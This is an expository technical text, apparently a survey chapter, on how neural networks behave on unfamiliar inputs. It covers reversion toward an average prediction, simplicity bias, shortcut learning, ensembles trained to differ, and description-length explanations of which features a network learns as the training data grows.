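Whether reversion makes a model act cautiously depends on the answers it learned to give. Kang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes. The model could name a class or abstain. A right answer earned +1, a wrong answer −4 and abstaining 0. If p is the probability of being right, naming a class beats abstaining on average only when p − 4(1 − p) > 0, which means p must exceed 80%.

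One model learned to predict the reward for each possible action, using squared error, and then took the action with the highest prediction. Each class is correct for one image in ten, so the constant value of naming any class is

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

Abstaining is always worth 0, so a model that fully reverts will abstain, but partial reversion is enough. On a familiar photograph of a car, an accurate model predicts +1 for "car" and −4 for every other class. If the prediction for "car" moves from +1 toward −3.5, it falls below 0 after 22% of the distance, so abstaining becomes the best option. As Kang and colleagues added more noise to photographs of cars, the model abstained more often.

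They compared it with an ordinary classifier trained on cross-entropy, whose OCS assigns each class a 10% probability. The classifier's predictions also reverted toward this OCS, but it still picked the most probable class. It never abstained, because abstaining was never a correct answer in its training data.

The comparison covered CIFAR-10, the office and household pictures, and the two collections with new subtypes. The reward predictor and the ordinary classifier earned similar rewards on familiar inputs, but the reward predictor earned increasingly more than the classifier as the shift grew. Kang and colleagues also included an idealized classifier, calibrated on the shifted data, that abstained when its confidence fell below the best threshold. The reward predictor beat the ordinary classifier by much more than it trailed the idealized one.

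Kang and colleagues do not claim that reward prediction is the best available method. They also left out an obvious competitor, an ordinary classifier that abstains when its confidence is below 80%, with no calibration on shifted data. Reversion could help that classifier too.

The cautious default comes from the rewards and the mix of training examples. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 0.1, naming a class would have a constant value of 0.1 − 0.09 = +0.01, and a fully reverted model would guess. If the penalty stayed at its original value but 90% of the training images showed cars, the constant value of "car" would be 0.9 − 0.4 = +0.5, and a fully reverted model would answer "car" whatever the image showed.

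### Inputs that move predictions away from the average

Kang and colleagues found two clear exceptions. The first was adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. They altered MNIST digits with a standard method that nudges each pixel in the direction that increases the loss. The altered digits were further from the training data than ordinary test digits, but the predictions were also further from the OCS. Signals were larger throughout the network, perhaps because the alterations made the inputs match the weights more closely.

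The second exception was a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions moved toward the OCS when Kang and colleagues blurred the faces, but away from it when they added impulse noise, which scatters extreme values across the pixels. More noise led to higher age estimates and larger internal signals. Kang and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

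If this explanation is right, the network carried its texture rule over to noise that had nothing to do with age, while blurring removed the texture the rule depends on. A preference for low-rank weights limits how many features a network responds to, but whether the network reverts to its average answer on a strange input depends on whether the input contains those features. Predicting this requires knowing what the network learned from its training data and how the new input differs from that data.

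### Why confidence can still grow along a ray

The theorem about scaled inputs requires inputs that can grow without limit, while the theorem by Kang and colleagues applies to inputs of limited length. Their experiments mostly change an image's content and keep pixel values in a normal range.

Both results can hold for the same network. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number a multiplies the output by a. Suppose a strange mango produces a signal of 0.4 in such a network, and we add a single bias of 0.85 at the end. Scaling the input by a makes the gap between the scores for "good" and "bad" 0.4a + 0.85, so confidence is 78% at a = 1 and above 99% at a = 10. Poor alignment makes the signal small for an input of a given length, but a long enough input compensates unless the signal is exactly zero.

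In all but one of Rocha and colleagues' GELU networks, the output kept growing on both sides. The exception showed both behaviors. Its hidden units all grew to the right and faded to zero to the left, where the output returned to the final bias. That bias need not equal the average training answer, so fading signals alone don't guarantee reversion to the OCS.

They attribute the difference between the two results to bounded softmax probabilities, normalization, and high-dimensional inputs that leave little besides the biases. Softmax can't be the full explanation, since the classifiers in the theorem about scaled inputs use it too. Normalization doesn't seem essential, because Kang and colleagues saw signals fade without it.

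Rocha and colleagues consider reversion in some respects the more dangerous failure, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible constant than a wildly wrong number. Their argument is most convincing for models that output a single number, since a predicted price of 3 dollars looks like any other price. When a classifier reverts, its lower confidence often reveals the problem.

### Later evidence and limits

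Research on networks that learn a series of tasks supports the idea of fading signals. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) trained networks on successive groups of CIFAR-100 classes without revisiting earlier groups. The average internal representations of past and future classes had almost no overlap with the directions that separated the current classes.

Lanzillotta and colleagues also derived how the remaining average signal disappears late in training. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, multiplies this signal by 1 − ηλ each time, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay strength. If ηλ is 0.0001, about 37% of the signal remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000.

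The derivation defines an unfamiliar class as one whose average representation has no overlap with the current classes, so it assumes part of what Kang and colleagues set out to explain. It also applies only to averages over a class. A network could confidently label half the images of an unfamiliar animal "cat" and the other half "dog", and its average output would still be an even split.

A constant error rate also doesn't show that a model has reverted to the average training answer. Naim and colleagues tested a transformer on nonlinear functions of ten variables. When they tripled the scale of the inputs, its normalized error rose from 0.23 to 0.77, and at larger scales it stayed close to the error of always predicting zero. Predictions for distant queries leveled off, as they had with polynomials, but that doesn't show reversion to the average either.

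Theory about extremely strange inputs may also not apply to moderate shifts. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built a warning system for models that make predictions from tables of data. It relies on these models being less certain about shifted data, so that retraining their final layers can more easily change those predictions without losing accuracy on familiar examples. The proof that this works requires a severe shift, and the shifts they tested did not meet its condition on any of the ten datasets where they checked, though the underlying effect still appeared on nine.

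For individual images, lower confidence flags some kinds of strange input better than others. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images and measured how many strange ones it also accepted. For a CIFAR-10 network, it accepted 11% of handwritten digits, 55% of photographs of house numbers and 64% of textures. For a CIFAR-100 network, the figures were 3%, 85% and 86%. Random acceptance at the same rate would let through 95% of strange images, so the CIFAR-100 network's confidence barely distinguished house numbers and textures from familiar images.

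Low-rank weights may contribute to this problem. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. Because all the training images share the look of their source, that look doesn't help predict the label, and training tends to discard it. In a network trained on colon tissue images, the 2,048-dimensional internal representations had an effective rank of only about 5.

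An image from a different source can then look familiar in the few directions that remain. Yang and colleagues proved that both confidence scores and distance-based detectors lose sensitivity under these conditions. In their tests, standard detectors could miss more than half of the strange images even under extreme shifts. Strange images had more of their signal outside the class directions in 38 of 40 comparisons, as Kang and colleagues' mechanism would predict. But the part inside those directions could still resemble a known class. Guiding training with a network that had learned from more varied images reduced the miss rate of three distance-based detectors by 11 to 13 percentage points.

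Smaller features can also cause a detector to miss a strange input. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) examines a method that flags images whose internal features lie far from those of the training classes. Shrinking the features of strange images to about half their original size made the detector classify all of them as familiar. It still did so when the features were zero and contained no information about the image.

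## When a simple clue and a complex clue both predict the answer

Whether a network reverts to a default or keeps applying a learned rule depends partly on which features it uses, and several features in the training data often predict the answer. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) give the example of telling white swans from bears. A rule based on color classifies almost every photograph correctly and fails only on polar bears. A rule based on shape could do even better, but it is more complicated. They built datasets where they controlled how simple and how reliable each feature was, and found that networks often used only the simplest one.

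### Slabs, digits and photographs

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that feature. Each example in their synthetic datasets is a list of numbers, or coordinates, usually 50, with one of two labels. In a linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single cut at zero separates them. In a slab coordinate, the two classes alternate in bands. With three bands, the negative examples lie in the middle and the positive ones on both sides, so separating them takes two cuts. Five bands take four cuts, and seven take six.

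Their main dataset has one linear coordinate and many five-band slab coordinates. Another has one five-band slab coordinate and many seven-band ones. In both, each coordinate alone predicts the label perfectly.

They also made a dataset of images, each with a handwritten MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. Either half alone is nearly enough to identify the class. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when it could learn only from the photographs.

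### Shuffling one feature at a time

To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled one feature among the test examples and left the others unchanged. Shuffling the photographs, for example, puts some zeros above trucks. Each photograph still looks normal but no longer helps predict the label. If the network's performance falls to chance, it depended on the shuffled feature, and if its outputs stay the same, it did not use that feature.

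They measured performance with AUC, the area under a curve that summarizes how well the network's scores separate the classes. AUC is 1.0 if every positive example scores higher than every negative one, and about 0.5 if the scores are unrelated to the labels and the classes are equally common.

Shuffling the simplest feature cut AUC to 0.5, while shuffling all the complex features at once left it at 1.0. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units trained on data with one linear coordinate and 249 slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear coordinate, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so the slabs were not too hard to learn.

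The images gave the same result. For GoogLeNet and three other standard image networks, AUC stayed at 1.00 when the photographs were shuffled and fell to between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were shuffled. The result also held for other pairs of digits and objects and, on the slab data, for other common optimizers, activation functions, regularization settings and sizes of the starting weights.

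Shah and colleagues then made the simple feature less reliable. For a tenth of the examples, they drew the linear coordinate from a narrow band around zero, regardless of the label. A cut at zero gets half of those examples right, so its best possible accuracy is 95%. Each of the other 49 coordinates was a seven-band slab that still predicted the label perfectly.

The networks kept using the linear coordinate and scored about 95% on new examples, even after a search over 180 combinations of training settings. They scored between 98% and 99.9% on the training examples, so they had memorized many of the exceptions instead of learning a slab that would have explained them all. Here, simplicity bias hurt performance on familiar inputs too. These networks had 40,000 training examples, and Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, found that the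 amount of data can change which feature a network uses.

### Why the simple feature wins

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. In their dataset, one coordinate, the linear one, equals the label, +1 or −1. Another, the slab coordinate, is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 at random for positive ones. The remaining coordinates are noise. They showed that after a fixed number of training steps from small random weights, the network will very probably classify new examples almost perfectly while relying almost entirely on the linear coordinate. With d coordinates, the weights on the linear coordinate are roughly √d times as large as those on the slab coordinate, and the slab weights barely move from their starting values.

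The linear coordinate gets a head start because, early in training, the weights on a coordinate grow roughly in proportion to the average of the label times that coordinate. For the linear coordinate, this product is 1 for every example. For the slab, the positive examples contribute +1 and −1 equally often and the negative ones contribute 0, so the average is zero. The proof uses a loss that drops to zero once an example is safely on the correct side of the boundary, so little training signal remains for learning the slab.

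Cross-entropy has a similar effect. If a network gives the correct answer probability q, the example pushes on the network's scores with a strength of 1 − q. This is 0.5 for an undecided network with two classes, but only 0.001 once q reaches 99.9%. If the network reaches that confidence using the digit alone, the push to learn anything about cars and trucks is about 500 times weaker than it was at the start.

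The order in which a network learns features also depends on the optimizer. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on MNIST digits with one extra pixel whose position also indicated the label. Networks trained with SGD learned mainly the digit first and the pixel later. Networks trained with Muon, a newer optimizer that makes updates equally large in all the directions it changes, learned both together. When the digit and the pixel later indicated different labels, the SGD network more often followed the digit and the Muon network more often followed the pixel.

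Brightening the pixel reversed the advantage. The model trained with SGD then relied mainly on the pixel, and the model trained with Muon did better on digits alone. A feature's strength in the data can therefore matter as much as the shape of the decision boundary it requires, and removing this form of simplicity bias can help or hurt.

### Confidence when the features conflict

A zero above a truck is off-distribution for a network trained on the joined images, and the zero points to a different answer than the truck does. Ideally, a network would be confident only when its features agree. Suppose two features are each right 95% of the time, with independent errors and equally common classes. If they agree, the odds for their answer are 19 × 19, or 361 to 1, which is a confidence of 99.7%. If they conflict, the odds are even. A network that uses only one of them is 95% confident in both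 cases.

The networks in the experiments behaved like this one-feature network. Shuffling the photographs barely changed the distribution of scores. A network that was 99.9% confident about a zero above a car would be about as confident about a zero above a truck. Shah and colleagues conclude that detectors that use a network's scores or confidence to identify strange inputs may fail in such cases. They inferred this from the similar score distributions and did not compare particular detectors.

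Blurring a photograph can weaken a network's internal signal, but swapping a car for a truck leaves the digit intact, so the signal stays strong and the network keeps classifying by the digit. A separate system could detect that the digit and the photograph don't match, but it would need information that the classifier had discarded.

The labels were consistent with recognizing either digits or vehicles, just as the mango rules agreed on every training example. The network's high confidence is a mistake only if the designers wanted it to recognize vehicles.

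### Shortcut learning

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) describe shortcuts as the shared cause of many deep learning failures. A shortcut works on both the training data and new data from the same source, so ordinary test scores can't distinguish it from the intended rule.

Photographs of cows are a well-known natural example. Most of them show grass, so a network can label them correctly by detecting grass. It may then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. A network may also describe an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Collecting more photographs may not help, because cows spend most of their time on grass.

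Geirhos and colleagues also trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the locations, so its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes were moved. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have taken this shortcut.

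Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real shortcuts are usually simpler than the features people want a network to use. If so, a strong simplicity bias would help explain why a change of background can ruin a network's accuracy. Their experiments show that the bias can be this strong, but not how often real shortcuts are the simplest features. In the experiment with the extra pixel, the network trained with SGD relied on the digit rather than a faint shortcut.

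### How far the results extend

The main objection is that the datasets are artificial. One NeurIPS reviewer of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) pointed out that one can always construct data on which a learner with a simplicity bias will fail, and asked for evidence that real data has the same structure. The reviewer also questioned whether digits are necessarily simpler than photographs, since the number of cuts is known for the slabs but only assumed for the images. Another reviewer thought the paper went too far in saying that simplicity bias "explains" failures on real data.

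Shah and colleagues also tested a network that started out using a complex feature, as another reviewer had proposed. They first trained the network on seven-band slabs alone, then replaced a slab it didn't use with a linear coordinate and trained it further. The network kept relying partly on the slabs but also began to use the linear coordinate. When they mixed at least half random weights into the starting network, it ended up using only the linear coordinate. Prior training can therefore weaken the simplicity bias, though it did not remove it here.

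Networks may instead learn the complex feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that seemed to depend on backgrounds had also learned useful features of the objects. Retraining only the last layer, which combines the features into an answer, matched or beat the best existing methods on standard tests of shortcut learning. According to *Complexity Matters* (2024), networks generally learn the complex feature if the shortcut is not a perfect predictor, though they learn it later when the shortcut is easier. They keep the shortcut even after learning the complex feature.

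A shortcut that perfectly predicts the answer does more damage. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) also retrained the last layer of a network, this one trained on MNIST digits joined to CIFAR photographs. Accuracy rose from 49% to 68%, still well below the baseline of 88%. The network had probably lost some of the information about the photographs before the last layer.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, tracked this loss during training. Their theory shows that a few input directions come to dominate a two-layer network of any width when its weights start very small. They then trained a much deeper network, ResNet-18, on joined images from ten classes, with each digit always above a photograph of the same kind of object. At intervals, they fitted a linear classifier to the last-layer features of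 randomly paired images to measure how well those features could still identify the photograph.

Accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with about 90% for a network trained only on photographs. It then fell by about 8 percentage points between the 64th and 256th passes through the training data. The fall disappeared when Tsoy and Konstantinov removed the limit on the size of the linear classifier's weights, but those weights then became about 50 times larger. The information about the photographs was still present, but the digit features had grown so large that the classifier with limited weights found it harder to use.

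The late fall also disappeared when the digit and the photograph had a 5% chance of disagreeing in training, though the network still favored the digits.

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes how a few counterexamples can have a large effect. Suppose that 5 of every 100 training images break the shortcut, and that a network trained with cross-entropy has come to assign 99.9% probability to the shortcut's answer. The 95 ordinary images push on the network's scores with a total strength of 95 × 0.001, or about 0.1. The 5 counterexamples push with a strength of 5 × 0.999, or about 5, roughly 50 times as much. At the start of training, when the network favored no answer, the ordinary images pushed 19 times as hard as the counterexamples. The paper reports that this reversal can overcome simplicity bias in capable models.

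The noisy slab experiment shows why counterexamples may fail to teach the intended rule. The linear coordinate there was also wrong on about 5% of the examples, but the networks memorized many of those examples and never learned the slabs. Counterexamples push a network to learn something besides the shortcut, but it can fit them by memorizing them.

### Training networks to differ

One remedy is to train several networks and combine their predictions, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues found that this works when several features are equally simple. Networks trained from different random starts used different slabs, and combining ten of them improved accuracy by about 20%. It didn't help when one feature was simpler than all the others. In a version of the noisy dataset where the linear coordinate was right 75% of the time, every network used that coordinate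 and made the same mistakes, so combining ten of them left accuracy at 75%.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, therefore trained networks together and penalized them for using the same features. Their method looks at input gradients, which measure how much a network's top score changes when each part of its input changes slightly. The total loss is

Σ_i L_i + λ × Σ_{i≠j} Σ_k ∇g_i(x_k) · ∇g_j(x_k),

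where L_i is the ordinary loss of network i, g_i is its top score, x_k is a training example and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an image has only two parts, a digit and a photograph. Two networks that both respond only to the digit might have gradients of (1, 0), whose product is 1. If one of them switches to the photograph, its gradient becomes (0, 1) and the product falls to 0.

They tested this on images with four parts, each of which predicted the label in training: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. For each part, they made a test set in which only that part predicted the label. The table gives the accuracy of the best network in each collection, where 50% is chance. The last column comes from training on images in which only the listed part predicted the label, and gives a rough upper limit.

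| Informative part | 32 ordinary networks | 8 networks with the penalty | 96 networks with the penalty | Trained on this part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.7% | 97.3% | 95.8% | 99.7% |
| House number | 50.0% | 82.1% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Clothing | 51.2% | 59.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| CIFAR photograph | 50.1% | 55.8% | 61.7% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary networks used the digit and learned almost nothing about the other parts. With the penalty, each of the other three parts was learned by some networks, though the photograph remained the hardest to learn.

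Gains on more natural images were modest. One test used photographs of activities whose setting changed between training and testing, such as climbing on rock and then on ice. The best network's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, and a simpler penalty on the size of each network's gradients did almost as well. On a collection of paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches, the best network's average accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.2% when it was tested on a style missing from its training data.

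Those figures are for the best network, which Teney and colleagues picked using the test results. The training data isn't enough to identify that network, so picking it requires outside information, such as a few labeled examples from the new conditions or the judgment of someone who knows the task and can inspect which part of the image each network uses.

*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that adjust themselves after deployment. It studies methods that adapt a trained image model to unlabeled test images by making its predictions more confident. Five runs of one such method on blurred images ended with almost identical average uncertainty, but their accuracy ranged from 33% to 45%, so greater confidence was a poor guide to whether the adaptation had worked.

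Shamsi and colleagues instead adapted several copies of the model's normalization settings, encouraged the copies to differ and combined the resulting predictions. Accuracy improved by 1% to 4%, depending on the kind of shift. Penalizing similar input gradients, as Teney and colleagues had done, stabilized the adaptation more than the other ways of making the copies differ.

Results are less encouraging for language models than for image networks. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained image networks in successive rounds on digits joined to CIFAR photographs, and the later networks extracted substantially more information from the photographs. In other image experiments, penalizing networks for representing the same examples as similar also produced more useful features than training them independently. But when Yunis tried four ways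 of making language models differ, none produced a group that predicted off-distribution text significantly better than independently trained models did.

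## How the amount of training data changes which clue a network uses

Shah and colleagues found that their networks usually relied on the simplest feature, but each of their experiments used a fixed amount of training data. Marty and colleagues varied the amount and found that networks switched features as it grew. More data moved networks from a shortcut to the intended feature in one setting, and from the intended feature to one that fails off-distribution in another. Marty and colleagues predicted the switching points with a theory that treats learning as data compression.

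### Two-part description length

Suppose Alice has a list of mangoes with their labels, and Bob has the same list without the labels. If "good" and "bad" are equally common, Alice can send Bob the labels at a cost of one bit each. She can also send him a rule for predicting the labels, followed by just enough information to correct its predictions. The total length of that message is

L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y_i | x_i),

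where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, and p(y_i | x_i) is the probability the rule gives to the correct label for mango i. A correct label costs 1 bit if the rule gave it a probability of 50%, about 0.014 bits at 99%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best rule is the one that makes the whole message shortest.

If the labels are partly random, even the best possible rule needs some bits for each label. That cost is the same whichever rule Alice picks, so Marty and colleagues leave it out. Averaged over datasets of N examples, the quantity to minimize is then

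L(p) + N × D(p),

where D(p) is the number of bits per example that the rule wastes compared with the best possible prediction. The cost of describing the rule is fixed, while the waste grows in proportion to N.

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.10 bits per example, while a robust rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.01. Over N examples, their totals are equal when 100 + 0.10N = 1,000 + 0.01N, which gives N = 900/0.09 = 10,000. With more examples than that, the robust rule has the lower total.

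A third rule uses quirks of the places where the data was collected. It takes 10,000 bits to describe and wastes no bits on the training distribution, but it fails on data from other places. It overtakes the robust rule at N = 9,000/0.01 = 900,000.

| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Rule that uses local quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 bits | 1,010 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,100 bits | 1,100 bits | 10,000 bits |
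| 100,000 | 10,100 bits | 2,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 900,000 | 90,100 bits | 10,000 bits | 10,000 bits |
| 2,000,000 | 200,100 bits | 21,000 bits | 10,000 bits |

The robust rule gives the shortest message only between 10,000 and 900,000 examples. If the third rule took only 1,050 bits to describe, its message would become shorter than the shortcut's at 9,500 examples, and the robust rule would never give the shortest message.

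This is Bayes' rule with a prior of 2^(−L). The robust rule predicts the labels better than the shortcut does, whereas the digit and photograph rules fit the joined images about equally well. Each training example therefore adds an average of 0.09 bits of evidence for the robust rule. A hundred examples past the switching point, the odds favoring it are already 2^9, or 512 to 1, so an ideal learner would switch abruptly.

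The noisy slab experiment is harder for this theory to explain. The linear coordinate was uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so relying on it wasted about 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits in total, yet the networks never switched to a slab rule. The theory can explain this only if a slab rule took those networks over 4,000 more bits to encode than the linear one, and Shah and colleagues did not measure that difference.

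### Digits, colors and watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on colored handwritten digits from EMNIST. The network had to predict whether a digit was at least five. Each image came from one of two environments. In one, images labeled "five or more" were red and the rest were green. In the other, the colors were reversed. The network received no environment label.

In the shortcut setting, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so color predicted the label 75% of the time, while the digit's shape always did. Knowing only the color leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty about each label, only slightly less than the 1 bit left when guessing. Networks trained on few images still relied mostly on color because it was easier to learn. With more images, they switched to shape.

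The watermark setting had equal numbers of images from the two environments, so color alone did not predict the label. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels, which limited a rule based on shape to 85% accuracy and left about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per example. They also replaced the rightmost column of each image with a watermark of 32 black or white pixels. Each environment had its own bank of 50 random patterns.

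A network that memorizes all 100 watermark patterns can identify which environment an image came from. The environment and the color together determine the label exactly, though neither does alone. This holds even for flipped labels, because the colors were assigned after the flips. As the amount of training data grew, networks relied first on shape and then on the watermarks.

That switch improves accuracy on new images from the same two environments, so it would raise scores on an ordinary validation test. But the memorized patterns are useless in an environment with different watermarks. At intermediate amounts of data, simplicity bias kept the networks using the feature that would still work there.

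Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes make a model more robust. Applying this would require knowing which feature is reliable. The same increase in data helped in the shortcut setting and hurt in the watermark setting, while accuracy on familiar images rose in both.

### Measuring the cost of a rule

To predict the switching points, Marty and colleagues needed the description length of each rule as a neural network learns it. They couldn't get this by counting the bits that store the parameters, because that count is the same whether the network uses color or shape. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units and about 850,000 parameters, which take up about 27 million bits at ordinary precision.

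They used sequential prediction instead, also known as prequential coding. Alice and Bob start with identical untrained networks and agree on a training procedure. Alice uses the untrained network's predictions to encode the first block of labels, then sends it to Bob. Both train on those labels and get the same new network, which Alice uses to encode the next block in fewer bits. By the end, Bob has all the labels and can train the final network himself, so Alice never needs to send its parameters.

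The message therefore covers both the labels and the network. To estimate the network's share, Marty and colleagues subtract what the labels would have cost if the final network had been available from the start:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [−log₂ p_i(y_i | x_i) + log₂ p_N(y_i | x_i)],

where p_i is the network trained on the examples before example i, and p_N is the final network. Suppose the final network needs 0.10 bits per label. If the first 100 labels cost 1 bit each, the next 900 cost 0.40 and the next 9,000 cost 0.15, the excess is 90 + 270 + 450 = 810 bits. A feature that the network learns from fewer examples has a smaller excess, so "simple" here means quick to learn.

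Such codes can be very short. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports encoding the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, about 2% of their uncompressed length, with a network that reached 99.5% accuracy on test images.

To estimate the description length of each feature, Marty and colleagues applied the method to networks trained on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They also included partly trained networks as candidates, since a network that recognizes only rough digit shapes has a shorter description but lower accuracy than one that recognizes them fully. For each training set size N, they predicted that a network would use the feature whose candidate had the shortest total description length.

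They then trained new networks on the unshuffled data and shuffled one feature at a time in the test images, much as Shah and colleagues had done. The observed switching point was the amount of data at which shuffling the new feature began to hurt accuracy more than shuffling the old one.

Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison while varying the reliability of the features and the number of watermark patterns. Networks switched to shape earlier when color was less reliable, and to watermarks earlier when shape was less reliable. Adding watermark patterns delayed the switch to watermarks. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

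The points also lay close to the line where prediction and observation are equal, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee, since the correlation could be that high even if every prediction were twice too large. The main mismatch was that real networks shifted gradually. Near a switching point they used both features, while the theory allowed only candidates that used one or the other.

### What the correlation supports

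The description lengths came from the same kind of network whose behavior they were meant to predict. The result therefore shows that the speed at which a network learns each feature alone predicts which feature it will use when several are available. It is weaker evidence that the network finds the shortest description in any absolute sense.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives two reasons why sequential prediction is not a rigorous measure of a model's description length. The length of the whole message and the length of the labels given the final network are both upper bounds, and the difference between two upper bounds may not be an upper bound. The argument also doesn't guarantee that a program of the estimated length could reproduce the model in a reasonable time. The estimates were typically several times larger than those from a stricter method, although the two correlated well,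 especially among similar datasets. If both estimates in the example were three times too large, the predicted switching point would be 30,000 instead of 10,000.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) supported the estimate with a proof in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*. They showed that, on average, the number of excess bits is at least the description length of the trained parameters, measured relative to the parameters the same training procedure would tend to produce on the same inputs if the labels varied. The proof requires the final network to give the training labels at least as much probability as an observer could infer for them from the inputs and the finished parameters. This condition fails for networks that fit their data badly or memorize it too strongly, and Yang and colleagues couldn't check it directly.

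Across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the excess had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test loss. On CIFAR-100, three badly fitted networks had a negative excess, which can't be a description length because description lengths are never negative. These tests used new images of the same kind as the training images, so they support the measure but don't test its predictions off-distribution.

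Memorization can also change what the estimate means. If a network memorizes N random yes/no labels, each label takes about 1 bit to encode when it first appears and almost none afterward, so the excess is about N bits even though the network has learned nothing useful about new examples. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) instead subtract the final network's loss on new examples, which brings the excess for random labels close to zero. Marty and colleagues also measured loss on unseen data.

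The method requires knowing the features in advance, which is the biggest practical obstacle to using it. Marty and colleagues could shuffle colors, shapes and watermarks separately because they had built the images. Someone with a collection of medical scans may not know which shortcuts it contains, or be able to remove one without changing the others. Real features also overlap, and a network may combine several that are each partly reliable.

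Marty and colleagues used 32-by-32-pixel images and a task with only two possible answers because each point on the learning curve required training a network from scratch. Their predictions are for networks that start untrained, since pretraining can make a complex feature easier to learn.

### Switches outside the colored digits

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar switch in small transformers. In one task, each sequence was a series of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the transformer had to predict the next ball. It could memorize the training urns and work out which one the balls came from, or estimate that urn's mix of balls from the draws so far. Memorizing is more accurate on the training urns, but estimating also works on new ones.

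When the number of urns was neither very small nor very large, the transformers first estimated from the draws and later moved toward memorizing. In simplified form, Wurgaft and colleagues model the log odds of memorizing as

γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is memorizing's advantage in loss and ΔK is its extra complexity. The constants α and γ describe how quickly evidence builds up. If α is 0, evidence grows in proportion to N, as in the formula that Marty and colleagues use. If α is 0.5, it grows with the square root of N, so doubling the extra complexity makes the switch take four times as long.

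Adding urns makes memorizing more complex and reduces its advantage, and the switching time grew faster than the number of urns. Transformers with wider layers moved toward memorizing more readily. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted three constants to the transformers' behavior, so the close match is weaker evidence than it would be if they had measured complexity separately. But the formula also predicted behavior in conditions they had left out of the fitting.

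In practice, getting more data often means adding a new source, which can change the correlations as well as the number of examples. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four hospital datasets. They compared networks trained on one hospital's images with networks trained on two hospitals' images, and tested both on the same two hospitals. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy among four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

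Adding the second hospital lowered this score in 43% of 108 comparisons, even though it made the training data more like the test data. When Compton and colleagues kept the number of training images fixed, the share rose to 51%.

They attribute the losses to a new shortcut. Edema, a buildup of fluid, appeared in 26% of the images from one dataset and 1% of those from another. Any mark left by a hospital's equipment therefore helps predict edema in the combined data, although it doesn't help within either hospital's data alone. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where the score fell, accuracy rose for the groups that the shortcut classifies correctly and fell for the others, as expected if the models had learned the shortcut.

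These results don't directly test the switching-point formula, which assumes that N grows while the training distribution stays the same. Adding data from a new hospital increases N but also changes how many bits each rule wastes. A larger dataset can therefore make a network more likely to use a shortcut, even when the extra examples are accurate and relevant.

### Which tasks gain from a stronger bias

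How much simplicity bias helps depends on the task as well as the amount of data. When Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions, they found that the best choice for the same images varied with the task. ReLU was close to the best for classifying digits, but activations that biased the network toward more complex functions clearly improved accuracy when it had to output the digit's value as a number.

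The best level of complexity also varied across 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can sharply change the answer. On 22 arithmetic and algebraic tasks, replacing ReLU with a single learned activation raised average accuracy from 20% to 62%. These comparisons mostly test models on new inputs of the same kind as their training data.

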